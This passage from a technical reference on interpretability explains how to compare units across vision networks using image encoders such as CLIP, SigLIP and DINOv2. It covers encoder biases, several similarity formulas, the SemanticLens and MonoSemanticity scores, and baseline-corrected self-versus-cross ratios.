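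$$X = T^{-1} S, \qquad S_{\text{images}} = X^\top X$$

The rows of $T$ are the text embeddings, the columns of $X$ are the unknown image embeddings, and $S$ contains the similarities between them. Once we know $X$, we can compute every image-to-image similarity in $S_{\text{images}}$.

Once all the image–text similarities are fixed, image-to-image similarities are not arbitrary, but they may still be inaccurate. The texts must be linearly independent, and if they point in similar directions, small errors grow. For example, if two text vectors are (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1), an image at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.856 with the second text. An error of 0.02 in that similarity would move the image's second coordinate from 0.6 to 0.8. Training may well leave errors of this size, because CLIP's text embeddings lie in a cone and its loss depends on differences between similarities.

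Herzog and Wang's experiments are more persuasive. Mistretta and colleagues had attributed CLIP's weak results on a simple collection of cat and dog photographs to misalignment. Herzog and Wang repeated the test and added encoders trained to compare images with images. CLIP's precision was 99.3 percent for text queries and 87.1 percent for image queries. On image queries, DINOv2 reached 81.8 percent and the larger DINOv3 reached 84.3 percent. Since these encoders have the same weakness, CLIP's lack of an image-to-image loss can't explain it.

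Their alternative explanation is that a single image does not specify what to search for. A photo of a cat on a sofa resembles photos of other cats, but also photos of dogs on sofas. More examples reduce the ambiguity. CLIP classified 84.2 percent of the cats and dogs correctly with one labelled image per class, and 99.7 percent with 16. Comparisons of units typically use about 20 images per unit, so they may be less affected by this ambiguity.

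Similarities also overlap in models trained with a different loss from CLIP's. In SigLIP's embeddings of ImageNet photographs, many pairs from the same class are less similar than pairs from different classes. SigLIP 2, whose training adds an image-to-image objective, has almost the same overlap.

Herzog and Wang also improved the direct search without replacing any image with a text. They embedded phrases like "a photo of a dog" for the ImageNet classes, found the directions along which these embeddings vary most, and kept only those directions of the image embeddings. For the small CLIP model, this raised average precision on 13 datasets from 41.6 to 49.0 percent, while Mistretta and colleagues' method reached 42.9. SigLIP gained 5.6 points and SigLIP 2 gained 5.8, so the improvement doesn't depend on whether training compared images with images.

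If the invented word helped only by focusing the search on the main object, it should have helped SLIP too, but Mistretta and colleagues found that it didn't. Herzog and Wang's projection did help SLIP, raising it from 35.6 to 39.4 percent. Some of the 2 to 3 points gained by the indirect search may therefore be specific to CLIP's loss, and Herzog and Wang acknowledge that their experiments do not strictly disprove misalignment. But an effect this small is no reason to discard image-to-image comparisons. The larger problem is that a similarity score reflects both the main object and everything else in the picture.

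The projection is not a good remedy when comparing units, because a unit may respond to something other than the main object. On photographs taken from cars, it lowered precision by 2.3 points for finding images with the same weather and by 1.0 point for finding images taken at the same time of day. If a unit responds to fog, the projection could remove the feature that the comparison should detect.

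### What an embedding contains and what cosine similarity measures

An embedding can encode a property that has little effect on cosine similarity. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025, *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*) trained linear classifiers on CLIP's embeddings of computer-generated scenes, each with two coloured objects. The classifiers predicted the colour of a given object, such as the cube, correctly in 96 percent of test scenes, compared with 12 percent for guessing. But the cosine similarity between the image and caption embeddings was higher for the right caption than for one with the two colours swapped only 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

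Koishigarina and colleagues attribute the failure to the match between images and texts. But a classifier's success in detecting a property from image embeddings doesn't guarantee that similarities between those embeddings reflect the property either. The vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although the sign of the second entry separates them perfectly. A classifier can rely on that entry alone, but the entry is too small to have much effect on cosine similarity. Evidence that a classifier can detect colour or position from an encoder's embeddings is therefore not enough to justify using their similarities to compare units that respond to colour or position.

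### Written words

Words in an image can have a large effect on its CLIP embedding. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted the Stroop test, in which people have to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. They printed ten colour words in each of ten colours to make 100 images, 90 of which had a mismatch between word and ink.

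CLIP first matched each image to one of ten sentences such as "The text says red". It identified the word in 88 of the 90 images where the word and ink colour conflicted. When the sentences described the ink colour instead, it picked the right one for only 18 of the 90. Teker and colleagues also compared the images with bare colour names, and 87 of the 90 were closer to the written word than to the ink colour. SigLIP 2, a newer encoder, identified all 90 words but only 5 of the ink colours.

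The effect holds across many designs. On 23,338 images with varied backgrounds and brightness, CLIP identified the word 99.5 percent of the time and the ink colour 15.9 percent. CLIP does represent colour. When Teker and colleagues replaced the colour words with scrambled ones, it chose the ink colour for about 78 percent of the images. But when they printed the invented word "zarp" and added it to the possible answers, CLIP chose "zarp" every time.

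All these tests compare images with texts, but comparing units requires similarities between images. Teker and colleagues examined those too, using images of plain colours, grey words and coloured words. Adding different words to the colours pushed the images' embeddings further apart than adding different colours to the words did, so the imbalance also exists within CLIP's image space.

The effect will usually be weaker in photographs, which contain much more than a word. In generated pictures of signs, CLIP matched a red "EXIT" sign to its word but a green "STOP" sign to its colour. Bhalla and colleagues also found the text of a sign among the main concepts in CLIP's embedding of a photograph.

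For units that respond to signs or packaging, text in the images can make the similarity score too low or too high. If a unit in each network responds to red cans but the brands differ between the two sets of images, the different names lower the cross-similarity, and a real match may look weak. If one unit responds to round labels and the other to bright yellow, but both sets happen to show the same brand, the shared name raises the score even though the units respond to different things.

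A simple check is to blur or paint over any text in the images, embed them again and compare the scores. It also helps to pass the edited images back through the two networks. If the activations stay high while the CLIP score changes a lot, the text affected the encoder but not the units. If the activations drop sharply, the units respond to the text itself, as CLIP's "Spider-Man" neuron partly does, and removing the text would remove a real part of the match.

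### Texture, edges and colour

Captions usually name objects and rarely describe brightness or fine texture, so CLIP's training does little directly to make the image encoder group images by these properties. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (Kamitani, 2026) measures how much captions convey by using linear regression to predict properties of 1,200 photographs from CLIP text embeddings of their captions. It repeats this with image embeddings from DINOv2 and from DreamSim, an encoder that combines CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO models and was trained on human judgements of similarity. The scores below are $R^2$ on photographs left out of the fitting, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

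| Property | CLIP embeddings of captions | DINOv2 | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or not | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Real-world size | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Red–green hue | 0.21 | −2.28 | 0.61 |
| Texture energy | 0.13 | −1.11 | 0.72 |
| Brightness | −0.04 | −1.24 | 0.74 |
| Spatial frequency (fineness of detail) | −0.06 | −1.93 | 0.54 |

The first column describes only captions, and CLIP's image encoder can represent more than its captions express. Bhalla and colleagues found the concepts "macro shot" and "black and white" in CLIP's embeddings of individual photographs, though nouns were by far the most common concepts across the datasets they tested. DINOv2's negative scores don't prove that it lacks these properties, because with 768 entries per embedding and only 1,200 photographs, the regression may have fitted chance patterns in its training data.

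CLIP's tendency to group images by subject matters most in early layers, where units often respond to edges, colours and textures. Suppose that a unit in each network responds to fine vertical stripes, and that each unit's top images are one third zebras, one third striped shirts and one third window blinds. If CLIP gives images of the same kind a similarity of 0.7 and images of different kinds 0.35, the cross-similarity is about 0.47. Now suppose that a unit in one network responds to horizontal edges and a unit in the other responds to vertical edges, but all the top images for both show buildings. Their cross-similarity is 0.7, so the mismatched pair scores well above the matched one.

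Cropping to the region that drives each unit removes some of the misleading objects, but an encoder that groups images by object still compares stripes poorly. For early layers, it is better to directly compare properties such as the dominant edge direction or average hue of the two sets of crops. Another option is correlating the two units' responses on held-out images, which needs no encoder.

### When CLIP is also one of the networks compared

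Using CLIP to compare CLIP's own units with another network's makes the encoder part of what it is supposed to judge. In a vision Transformer, a neuron in a late layer adds its output to the running total from which the final embedding is computed. Ignoring the later processing steps, the embedding of an image is

$$e = a\,w + r$$

where $a$ is the neuron's activation, $w$ is the direction that it writes to, and $r$ is everything else. Take two images for which $r$ has length one and a similarity of 0.3, and let $w$ have length one and be perpendicular to both. If the neuron's activation is 0.5 on both images, their similarity is $(0.3 + 0.25)/1.25 = 0.44$. The neuron itself has raised it from 0.30 to 0.44.

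A CLIP unit's top-activating images all have high activations on that unit, which raises the unit's self-similarity. This shared activation raises the cross-similarity only if the other unit's images also activate the CLIP unit. In that case, the CLIP score partly repeats the response correlation that was used to pair the units. A score that divides cross-similarity by self-similarity could therefore be too high or too low.

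A related bias affects comparisons of several networks. Suppose researchers use CLIP to test whether a classifier's units have better counterparts in OpenCLIP or in DINOv2. OpenCLIP also learned from captions, so its units are likely to group images much as CLIP's embeddings do. Their top images will tend to be more coherent as measured by CLIP, and OpenCLIP may score higher for that reason alone.

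The same concern applies to CLIP's relatives. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 also learned from images and captions, and DreamSim contains CLIP models. LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images, is a less obvious relative that uses a CLIP encoder as its visual component. DINOv2 is an outside encoder for a comparison between CLIP and a classifier, but not for one between OpenCLIP and DINOv2, a pair that Dravid and colleagues also matched. For that pair, a classifier trained on labels would be more neutral, although its embeddings will favour the classes it learned.

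One can estimate CLIP's bias towards its own units by scoring the same pairs with CLIP and with an outside encoder. Suppose 100 pairs include a CLIP unit and 100 don't, and all 200 are ranked by score under each encoder, with 1 as the highest. If the CLIP pairs have an average rank of 100 under the outside encoder but 70 under CLIP, scoring with CLIP moves them up by 30 places on average. CLIP's ranking may still be the better one, because CLIP may recognise features that the outside encoder misses, but any conclusion that depends on those 30 places needs other evidence.

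### Comparing encoders

Herzog and Wang compared four encoders of similar size by classifying images from 11 datasets without using text. For each class, they averaged the embeddings of a few labelled images, then assigned each new image to the class with the most similar average. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Encoder | What its training compares | 1 labelled image per class | 16 per class |
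|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | images with texts | 43.4 | 73.5 |
| SigLIP | images with texts | 57.3 | 82.5 |
| SigLIP 2 (2025) | images with texts, and images with images | 58.0 | 83.0 |
| DINOv2 | images with images | 59.6 | 78.2 |

SigLIP outperforms DINOv2 with 16 images per class, so an encoder can learn useful image-to-image similarities from captions alone. SigLIP also outperforms the original CLIP by a wide margin, which makes the original CLIP hard to justify as a default except for comparison with older results. But the encoders were trained on different data, so the table does not isolate the effect of the loss.

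No encoder was best at everything. DINOv3, also from 2025, had the highest average precision in Herzog and Wang's image searches, at 70.8 percent against 58.6 for SigLIP 2, though the DINOv3 model was larger. Its lead was largest for finding photographs of the same Oxford landmark, at 91.4 percent against 52.5. SigLIP 2 was slightly better at finding cars of the same model, at 70.8 percent against 68.6.

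Changing from one CLIP model to another usually makes less difference. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) used two CLIP models of different sizes to compute how similar each image in six test sets was to its nearest neighbour in ImageNet's training set. The two models' similarities correlated at 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the test set. This agreement is reassuring about the choice of model size, but it can't reveal a weakness that both models share, such as sensitivity to written words.

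Using a different kind of encoder can reverse a conclusion. Kamitani used caption embeddings, DINOv2 and DreamSim to define changes in an image, such as a change in brightness, and tested where brain areas and vision networks responded to these changes in matching ways. For brightness, the best match was in early visual areas with DINOv2 and DreamSim, but in higher areas with caption embeddings. For the difference between animals and other things, it was in higher areas with all three. All three could predict whether a photograph showed an animal, but only DreamSim could predict brightness better than guessing the average. In this study, the encoders agreed on the property that all of them represented well.

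### Choosing and reporting a second encoder

The main encoder should group images by the kind of property the units might respond to, and should not be related to either network. For units in deep layers that seem to respond to objects, SigLIP 2 is a reasonable choice if neither network learned from captions. If one of them did, DINOv2 or DINOv3 is safer, as long as the other network is not a DINO model. For early layers, direct measurements of colour, edges or texture should replace the encoder or at least accompany it.

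The second encoder should be trained in a different way from the first. SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 make a better pair than two sizes of CLIP, although SigLIP 2's image-to-image objective makes them less independent than SigLIP and DINOv3. If either encoder is related to one of the networks being compared, researchers should disclose this and report that encoder's results separately.

Raw scores from two encoders are not comparable, because their embeddings occupy cones of different widths. Each encoder therefore needs its own threshold, such as the score that only 5 percent of randomly paired units exceed. Suppose 150 of 200 pairs exceed the threshold under the first encoder, 140 under the second, and 125 under both. The report should give all three numbers and treat the 125 as the matches that do not depend on the choice of encoder. Another 40 pairs pass under only one encoder. Their images are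 worth looking at, because a shared brand name or background is often easy to see. The report should also name the exact version of each encoder, state whether the embeddings were centred and which images were used to compute the mean, and give the rank correlation between the two encoders' scores across all 200 pairs.

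## Turning two sets of images into one similarity score

Two units with 20 top-activating images each give 400 cosine similarities. A formula has to reduce these to one number, and different formulas can rank the same pairs of units differently.

### Three formulas on one example

Let $a_1, \dots, a_k$ be the embeddings of the first unit's images and $b_1, \dots, b_k$ those of the second's, all scaled to length one. Cross-similarity is the mean over every combination:

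$$S_{\text{cross}} = \frac{1}{k^2} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_i \cdot b_j$$

Another option is to average each unit's embeddings first and then take the cosine between the two means, $\bar a$ and $\bar b$:

$$S_{\text{means}} = \frac{\bar a \cdot \bar b}{\|\bar a\| \, \|\bar b\|}$$

The average best match finds the most similar image in the second set for each image in the first:

$$S_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \max_j \, a_i \cdot b_j$$

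Swapping the two units can change this last score, so a symmetric version averages both directions.

Suppose an encoder gives every photograph of a dog the embedding (1, 0) and every photograph of a car (0, 1). Unit A's top three images are two dogs and a car, unit B's are a dog and two cars, and unit C's are three dogs.

| Formula | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-similarity | 0.44 | 0.67 |
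| Cosine between means | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Best match, from A | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Best match, to A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best match, both directions | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Cross-similarity measures how often a random image from one set resembles a random image from the other. For A and B, four of the nine pairs match. Even an exact copy of A, with two dogs and a car, would score only 5/9 (0.56), less than C's 0.67, because cross-similarity favours sets whose images are all alike.

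The cosine between means corrects for this. The product $\bar a \cdot \bar b$ equals the cross-similarity, which the cosine divides by the lengths of the two means. A mean is short when the embeddings it averages point in different directions, so the division compensates for variety within each unit, much as the self-versus-cross ratio does. A copy of A now scores 1, and unit B scores less because its mixture has different proportions.

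The best match doesn't depend on the proportions of each kind of image in the two sets. A's and B's sets both contain dogs and cars, so every image in one has a perfect match in the other, but the car in A's set has no such match in C's. Of the three methods, the best match is the most useful for judging whether two polysemantic units respond to the same kinds of things.

### Where the formulas go wrong

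The cosine between means can be 1 even when one unit responds to either of two things and the other responds only to both together. For example, if dog images have the embedding (1, 0) and car images have (0, 1), a unit whose images are half dogs and half cars has the mean (0.5, 0.5). Another unit responds only to dogs sitting in cars, and all of its images have the embedding (0.71, 0.71). The two means point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1, while the average best match is 0.71.

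CLIP's cone causes a more serious problem. Take two sets of 20 images drawn at random, with an average similarity of 0.3 both within and between the sets. The squared length of each mean is then

$$\|\bar a\|^2 = \frac{1}{20} \cdot 1 + \frac{19}{20} \cdot 0.3 = 0.335$$

and the cosine between the means is 0.3/0.335, or 0.90. Averaging cancels what is particular to each image and keeps the direction that all images share. Two units that respond to a coherent, matching feature might have a cross-similarity of 0.6 and self-similarities of 0.65. Their means also have a cosine of 0.90, so the formula can't tell this match from two random sets.

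Mean-centring fixes this. Under the earlier conversion, which turns a similarity of *s* into (*s* − 0.3)/0.7, the random sets' score falls to about 0, while the matching units' score falls only to 0.82. Anyone who compares mean embeddings should centre them first, or at least compute the random baseline with the same formula and the same number of images.

The best match has its own upward bias, because the highest of many similarities can be high by chance. If the similarities between unrelated images follow a bell curve with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1, the best of 5 will average about 0.42, the best of 20 about 0.49 and the best of 50 about 0.52. Scores computed with different *k* are therefore not comparable.

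One image can also be the best match for many others. If A's images are 20 dogs and B's are 19 cars and a dog, the best-match score from A to B is 1.00 in the idealised encoder, because every image in A matches B's one dog. From B to A, it is 0.05. A large gap between the two directions is informative, so it is better to report both scores than only their average.

The amount of computation matters when there are many pairs to score. Two models with 40,000 neurons each form 1.6 billion pairs, so 400 comparisons per pair would make 640 billion. Cross-similarity and the cosine between means need only one dot product per pair once each unit has its mean embedding. The best match needs all 400 comparisons, so it suits a smaller set of pairs that another rule has already selected.

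### SemanticLens

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* builds a toolkit on mean embeddings. For each unit, SemanticLens collects the images with the highest activations and crops them with concept relevance propagation, which traces a unit's activation back to the parts of the input responsible for it. The crop leaves out parts that contribute less than 1 percent of the highest contribution. Concept relevance propagation did not yet exist for vision Transformers, so the researchers used enlarged maps of the unit's activation for those models.

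An encoder $F$ then embeds the set of crops $\mathcal{E}_k$, and their average represents unit $k$:

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_k|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{E}_k} F(x)$$

In the ImageNet experiments, 30 images per unit were enough for the average to settle. The main encoder was Mobile-CLIP, a compact relative of CLIP, but for a skin lesion classifier the researchers used a CLIP model trained on such images. The formula averages the embeddings without first scaling them to length one, so an image whose embedding is twice as long as another's counts twice as much.

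Because text and images share CLIP's space, a user can search for units with a word. SemanticLens returns the unit that maximises

$$s(\vartheta_{\text{probe}}, \vartheta) - s(\vartheta_{\text{null}}, \vartheta)$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity, $\vartheta_{\text{probe}}$ is the embedding of the query and $\vartheta_{\text{null}}$ is that of an empty text template. Suppose one unit has a similarity of 0.28 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.20 with the empty template, while another has 0.30 and 0.26. The first wins by 0.08 to 0.04, although its raw similarity to the query is lower. Labelling works the same way with a list of candidate words. A unit gets the best word on the list, or none if no word beats the empty text.

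The researchers tried this on ResNet50v2, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. A search for "person" found one unit for hijabs and another for dark skin, and the classifier used the dark-skin unit to recognise steel drums. More than a hundred units received the label "dog", but none matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford.

To compare two units, SemanticLens takes the cosine between their mean embeddings. To compare two networks $M$ and $N$, it applies the best-match idea to units instead of images:

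$$S_{M \to N} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{\vartheta \in M} \max_{\vartheta' \in N} s(\vartheta, \vartheta')$$

Suppose $M$ has two units whose closest counterparts in $N$ have similarities of 0.9 and 0.7, and $N$ has a third unit whose closest counterpart in $M$ has a similarity of only 0.2. $N$ covers most of what $M$ represents, so $S_{M \to N}$ is 0.8, but $S_{N \to M}$ is only 0.6 because $M$ has no close counterpart to $N$'s third unit.

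This formula needs no response correlations, because it pairs each unit with the one whose images look most similar. As with the highest-correlation rule, a larger $N$ raises the result by chance, unless researchers choose the partners on one half of the images and score them on the other. The cone can also raise the result. Incoherent units can have mean embeddings with a cosine of 0.9, as calculated above, so two networks full of such units could appear to respond to nearly all the same things.

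SemanticLens's most detailed comparison avoids these problems because it looks at individual units. It compares ResNet50 with ResNet50v2, which was trained for longer and is more accurate. Both networks have units for birds, but ResNet50v2 also has more specific units, such as ones for particular textures of dog fur. ResNet50 has a unit for mop-like things that it uses to recognise both mops and Komondors, a breed of dog with a coat like a mop, while ResNet50v2 has a unit specific to the breed. A single score for these two units would fall in the middle, as it did for A and C, and would not show that one unit responds to a broader category than the other.

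SemanticLens also measures properties of units within one network. Its "clarity" is what this reference calls self-similarity, and for embeddings of length one it can be computed from the mean alone:

$$\text{clarity} = \frac{k}{k-1} \left( \|\bar a\|^2 - \frac{1}{k} \right)$$

For unit A, this is $\frac{3}{2}\left(\frac{5}{9} - \frac{1}{3}\right) = \frac{1}{3}$, which is correct because only one of its three pairs of images matches. "Polysemanticity" is computed by splitting a unit's images into two clusters and subtracting the cosine between the clusters' summed embeddings from 1. For A, with the dogs in one cluster and the car in the other, it is 1. "Redundancy" is the average similarity between each unit and its closest neighbour in the same set.

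Units in the last layer before the output were clearer in ResNets than in vision Transformers, and clearer in ResNet50v2 than in ResNet50. Units in the wide ResNet101 were more redundant, and those in the narrow ResNet18 were more polysemantic. Randomly switching off units during training made the units of another classifier, VGG-13, clearer but more redundant. It had little effect on two ResNets. A low cross-similarity between a ResNet and a Transformer may therefore come partly from the Transformer's units being less clear.

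High similarity between mean embeddings doesn't prove that two units have the same function either. The researchers give the example of zebra stripes and striped boarfish stripes, which are close in meaning, but a classifier that has to tell the two animals apart may use them very differently.

### Weighting images by activation

All the scores so far treat a unit's strongest image and its twentieth as equally important. The MonoSemanticity score, from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, weights them by activation. It was designed for single units, and it agreed with most people's choices in a user study. First it rescales a unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

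$$\tilde a_n = \frac{a_n - \min_{n'} a_{n'}}{\max_{n'} a_{n'} - \min_{n'} a_{n'}}$$

Then it averages the similarities $s_{nm}$ between all pairs of different images, weighting each pair by the product of its two activations:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m \, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

If unit A's rescaled activations are 1 for each dog, 0.5 for the car and 0 for every other image, the weights of the three pairs are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Only the first pair matches, so the score is 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1/2, compared with 1/3 without weights.

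This formula is from the version published at NeurIPS. The formula in an earlier version divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights, which would give rarely active units scores near zero however similar their images were. But the earlier version reports scores as high as 1.00 for SAE latents, so its results seem to come from the corrected formula. A reimplementation should divide by the sum of the weights.

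The paper uses weights because units differ in how specialised they are, which makes it hard to choose one *k* for all of them. But many weak activations can together outweigh a few strong ones. Suppose a unit has a rescaled activation of 1 on 20 images and 0.05 on the other 49,980. The 190 pairs among the top 20 images have a total weight of 190. The pairs among the remaining images weigh 0.0025 each but add up to more than 3 million. The pairs among the top images then make up about 0.006 percent of the total weight in the score.

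This matters most when comparing neurons with SAE latents. If a neuron takes both positive and negative values, zero can fall in the middle of its range, and rescaling turns it into a weight of around 0.5, whereas an inactive latent has a weight of 0. In the last layer of a CLIP model, with DINOv2 as the encoder, the original neurons scored 0.0135 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.0002. Such uniform scores suggest that the formula was mostly measuring the average similarity of ImageNet photographs, so they don't show that every neuron's top images were equally unrelated.

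The score extends easily to two units. Write $\tilde a_n$ for the first unit's rescaled activation on image $n$ and $\tilde b_m$ for the second's on image $m$:

$$\text{MS}_{AB} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde b_m \, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde b_m}$$

The condition $n \neq m$ excludes comparisons of an image with itself when the same probe set is used for both units. Suppose the first unit has weights of 1 for a dog and 0.5 for a car, and the second has weights of 1 for another dog and 0.2 for another car. The two matching pairs have weights of 1 and 0.1, out of a total of 1.8, so the score is 0.61, compared with 0.5 without weights. Applying the formula only to each unit's top images would prevent weak activations from dominating.

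Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, make that restriction in a related measure for single units, the C-Score. DUNE is a method that splits a polysemantic neuron into several more specific subunits whose activations add up to the original. To test whether the subunits are coherent, the C-Score takes the 100 images with the highest activation and computes

$$C = \frac{\left\| \sum_i w_i e_i \right\|^2 - \sum_i w_i^2}{\left( \sum_i w_i \right)^2 - \sum_i w_i^2}$$

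where $w_i$ is the rescaled activation and $e_i$ is an embedding of length one. The squared sum includes each image's similarity with itself, so the formula subtracts those terms. For unit A with weights of 1, 1 and 0.5, the result is $(4.25 - 2.25)/(6.25 - 2.25) = 0.5$, the same as the MonoSemanticity score.

The C-Score takes its embeddings from the network under study, at the position in the image where the unit is most active. This makes sense within one network, but embeddings from two different networks have no common space in which to compare them. Scoring a pair of units across networks would require embeddings from CLIP or another shared encoder instead.

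On DINOv2, the C-Score was 36.2 percent for the original neurons, 56.9 for the best SAE variant and 64.9 for DUNE. Bağcı and colleagues also had three vision-language models choose the more coherent of two image grids. The models chose DUNE's units in 67 percent of comparisons, but chose those of Semi-NMF, an older factorisation method with a C-Score of 51.2, in 78 percent. The grids showed only each unit's top nine images, while the C-Score covers 100, which may explain part of the disagreement.

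### Comparing names instead of images

Another approach is to name each unit and compare the names. Early naming methods, such as Network Dissection, needed a large collection of images with detailed annotations. Oikarinen and Weng's *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) instead uses CLIP to estimate how well each word in a list fits each probe image. It then gives each unit the word whose fit across the images most closely follows the unit's activations.

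Names are easy to read and make it simple to summarise a network, for instance by counting its units for each concept, but they are coarse. If two networks each have a hundred units named "dog", 10,000 pairs share a name, and the names don't distinguish the pairs that respond to the same breed, body part or pose. Units that respond to the same thing can also get different names, such as "dog" and "puppy". Comparing the names' text embeddings reduces this second problem, but the cone effect makes even unrelated names look similar, so these scores also need a baseline.

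A fixed list of words can leave out what a unit responds to. When the SemanticLens researchers examined the units ResNet50v2 uses to recognise oxen, some matched nothing on their list. The researchers looked at the images and found that these units responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. Two networks could share all three units, and comparing the units' names would not show that they match.

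*Describe-and-Dissect*, by Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), uses language models to describe units, so it does not depend on such a list. One can test whether such descriptions could replace the images by computing image similarity and description similarity for many pairs of units and correlating the two. If the correlation were 0.5, a linear prediction from description similarity would account for only a quarter (0.5²) of the variation in image similarity, and the descriptions would be more useful for explaining a match than for measuring it.

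### From pairs of units to layers and networks

The usual summary of a layer is the mean score over its units or pairs, but two layers with the same mean can be very different. If 100 pairs all score 0.6, the networks agree moderately on all of their units. If 50 score 0.9 and 50 score 0.3, they agree closely on half of their units and hardly at all on the rest.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports MonoSemanticity scores that vary this much for the last layer of a CLIP model, with DINOv2 as the encoder. It uses Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, in which nested groups of latents must each reconstruct the layer's activations.

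| | Units | Mean | Standard deviation | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 768 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SAE, same width | 768 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| SAE, 4 times as wide | 3,072 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| SAE, 64 times as wide | 49,152 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.00 | −0.12 |

The number of latents above any given score keeps rising with SAE width. The widest SAE therefore has the most coherent latents, but it also has many incoherent ones, which bring its mean score below that of the SAE with 3,072 latents. The highest score is also a poor summary, because a latent that is active on only two images gets the similarity of that single pair, so a score of 1.00 could come from two copies of one photograph.

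A histogram shows these differences, and so does the share of pairs that score above a threshold set using randomly paired units. Either should be reported with the number of units left out. The C-Score's averages, for example, exclude units that are never active on the evaluation images. If 400 of a network's 1,000 units are inactive, a mean of 0.6 describes only the other 600.

Redundant units also affect the mean. ResNet50v2 has a hundred or more dog units, and each one would raise the score of a second network that represents dogs well, while missing a concept that has a single unit would barely lower the score. Averaging within groups of similar units first, and then across groups, gives each concept equal weight. The score then measures how many concepts the networks share instead of how many units.

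The same choice arises when combining layers. Suppose a first layer of 96 units scores 0.9 and a later one of 4,096 units scores 0.5. The mean over all units is 0.51, because the first layer makes up only 2 percent of them, but the mean of the two layers is 0.7. It is better to report a score for each layer, because readers can't tell from either mean that the networks agree much more closely in the first layer.

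## Correcting for variation within each unit: the self-versus-cross ratio

As the dog-and-car example showed, cross-similarity is biased towards units whose images are all alike, and this bias also affects averages over layers and networks. If a unit that responds to fine stripes has a self-similarity of 0.55, its exact counterpart in another network would score only about 0.55 against it. A strawberry unit and a raspberry unit with a cross-similarity of 0.70 would rank above this perfect match.

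Self-similarity also depends on the probe set. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) uses CLIP to measure how similar images of the same class are in ImageNet and in LAIONet, a collection of web images for the same classes. In almost two thirds of the classes, LAIONet's images were significantly less similar to each other than ImageNet's. The same unit, if it responds to one of these classes, would therefore tend to have a lower self-similarity on LAIONet than on ImageNet, and a lower raw score against an identical copy of itself.

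Uncorrected scores can also add noise to a comparison across many pairs. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), which labels units with Describe-and-Dissect, took 500 random pairs from the 1,000 units in the last layer of a ResNet-50. Across these pairs, the similarity between the two units' top 10 images had a correlation of 0.44 with the similarity between their labels. Some of the scatter may arise because two varied sets of images get a lower score than two uniform sets, even if their labels agree equally well.

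### The ratio with and without a baseline

The self-versus-cross ratio divides the cross-similarity by an average of the two self-similarities, $S_A$ and $S_B$. The average can be arithmetic or geometric:

$$R_{\text{arith}} = \frac{S_{\text{cross}}}{(S_A + S_B)/2}, \qquad R_{\text{geo}} = \frac{S_{\text{cross}}}{\sqrt{S_A S_B}}$$

Each self-similarity is a mean over the $k(k-1)/2$ pairs of different images. *CoCoG* (2024), a method for generating images from human concepts, defines diversity as 1 minus the same mean of CLIP similarities.

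In the example used for the rest of this section, unit A has a self-similarity of 0.80, unit B has a self-similarity of 0.70, and their cross-similarity is 0.60. The arithmetic mean of the self-similarities is 0.75 and the geometric mean is 0.748, so dividing the cross-similarity by either mean gives a ratio of 0.80.

Li and colleagues compared these quantities without dividing them. They grouped correlated neurons from two networks into clusters and plotted two averages side by side for each cluster: the correlation between neurons of different networks, and the arithmetic mean of the correlations within each network. Applied within one network, their formula includes each neuron's correlation with itself. For four neurons whose correlations with each other are all 0.5, this raises the average to 0.625, so self-similarity should exclude each neuron's comparison with itself.

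A ratio of 0.80 looks like a close match, but CLIP gives even unrelated photographs a positive similarity. Suppose the random baseline $b$ is 0.50. Two unrelated units with these self-similarities would then have a ratio of about 0.50/0.75, or 0.67. Subtracting the baseline from every term moves this floor to zero:

$$R_{\text{arith}}^{(b)} = \frac{S_{\text{cross}} - b}{(S_A + S_B)/2 - b} = \frac{0.60 - 0.50}{0.75 - 0.50} = 0.40$$

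The cross-similarity is therefore 40 percent of the way from the similarity of random images to the average similarity within the units. The geometric version uses $\sqrt{(S_A - b)(S_B - b)}$ as its denominator and gives 0.41.

The geometric and arithmetic ratios differ more when one unit is much more coherent than the other. With many images per unit, the cross-similarity is close to the dot product of two mean vectors, and the self-similarities are close to the squared lengths of those vectors. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the lengths, so the geometric ratio has a maximum of 1. The arithmetic ratio can have a lower maximum. If the self-similarities exceed the baseline by 0.40 and 0.10, their geometric mean is 0.20 and their arithmetic mean is 0.25, so the arithmetic ratio cannot exceed 0.80. The arithmetic ratio is better if a difference in breadth should count against a match,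 and the geometric ratio is better for testing only whether the two sets of images point in the same average direction.

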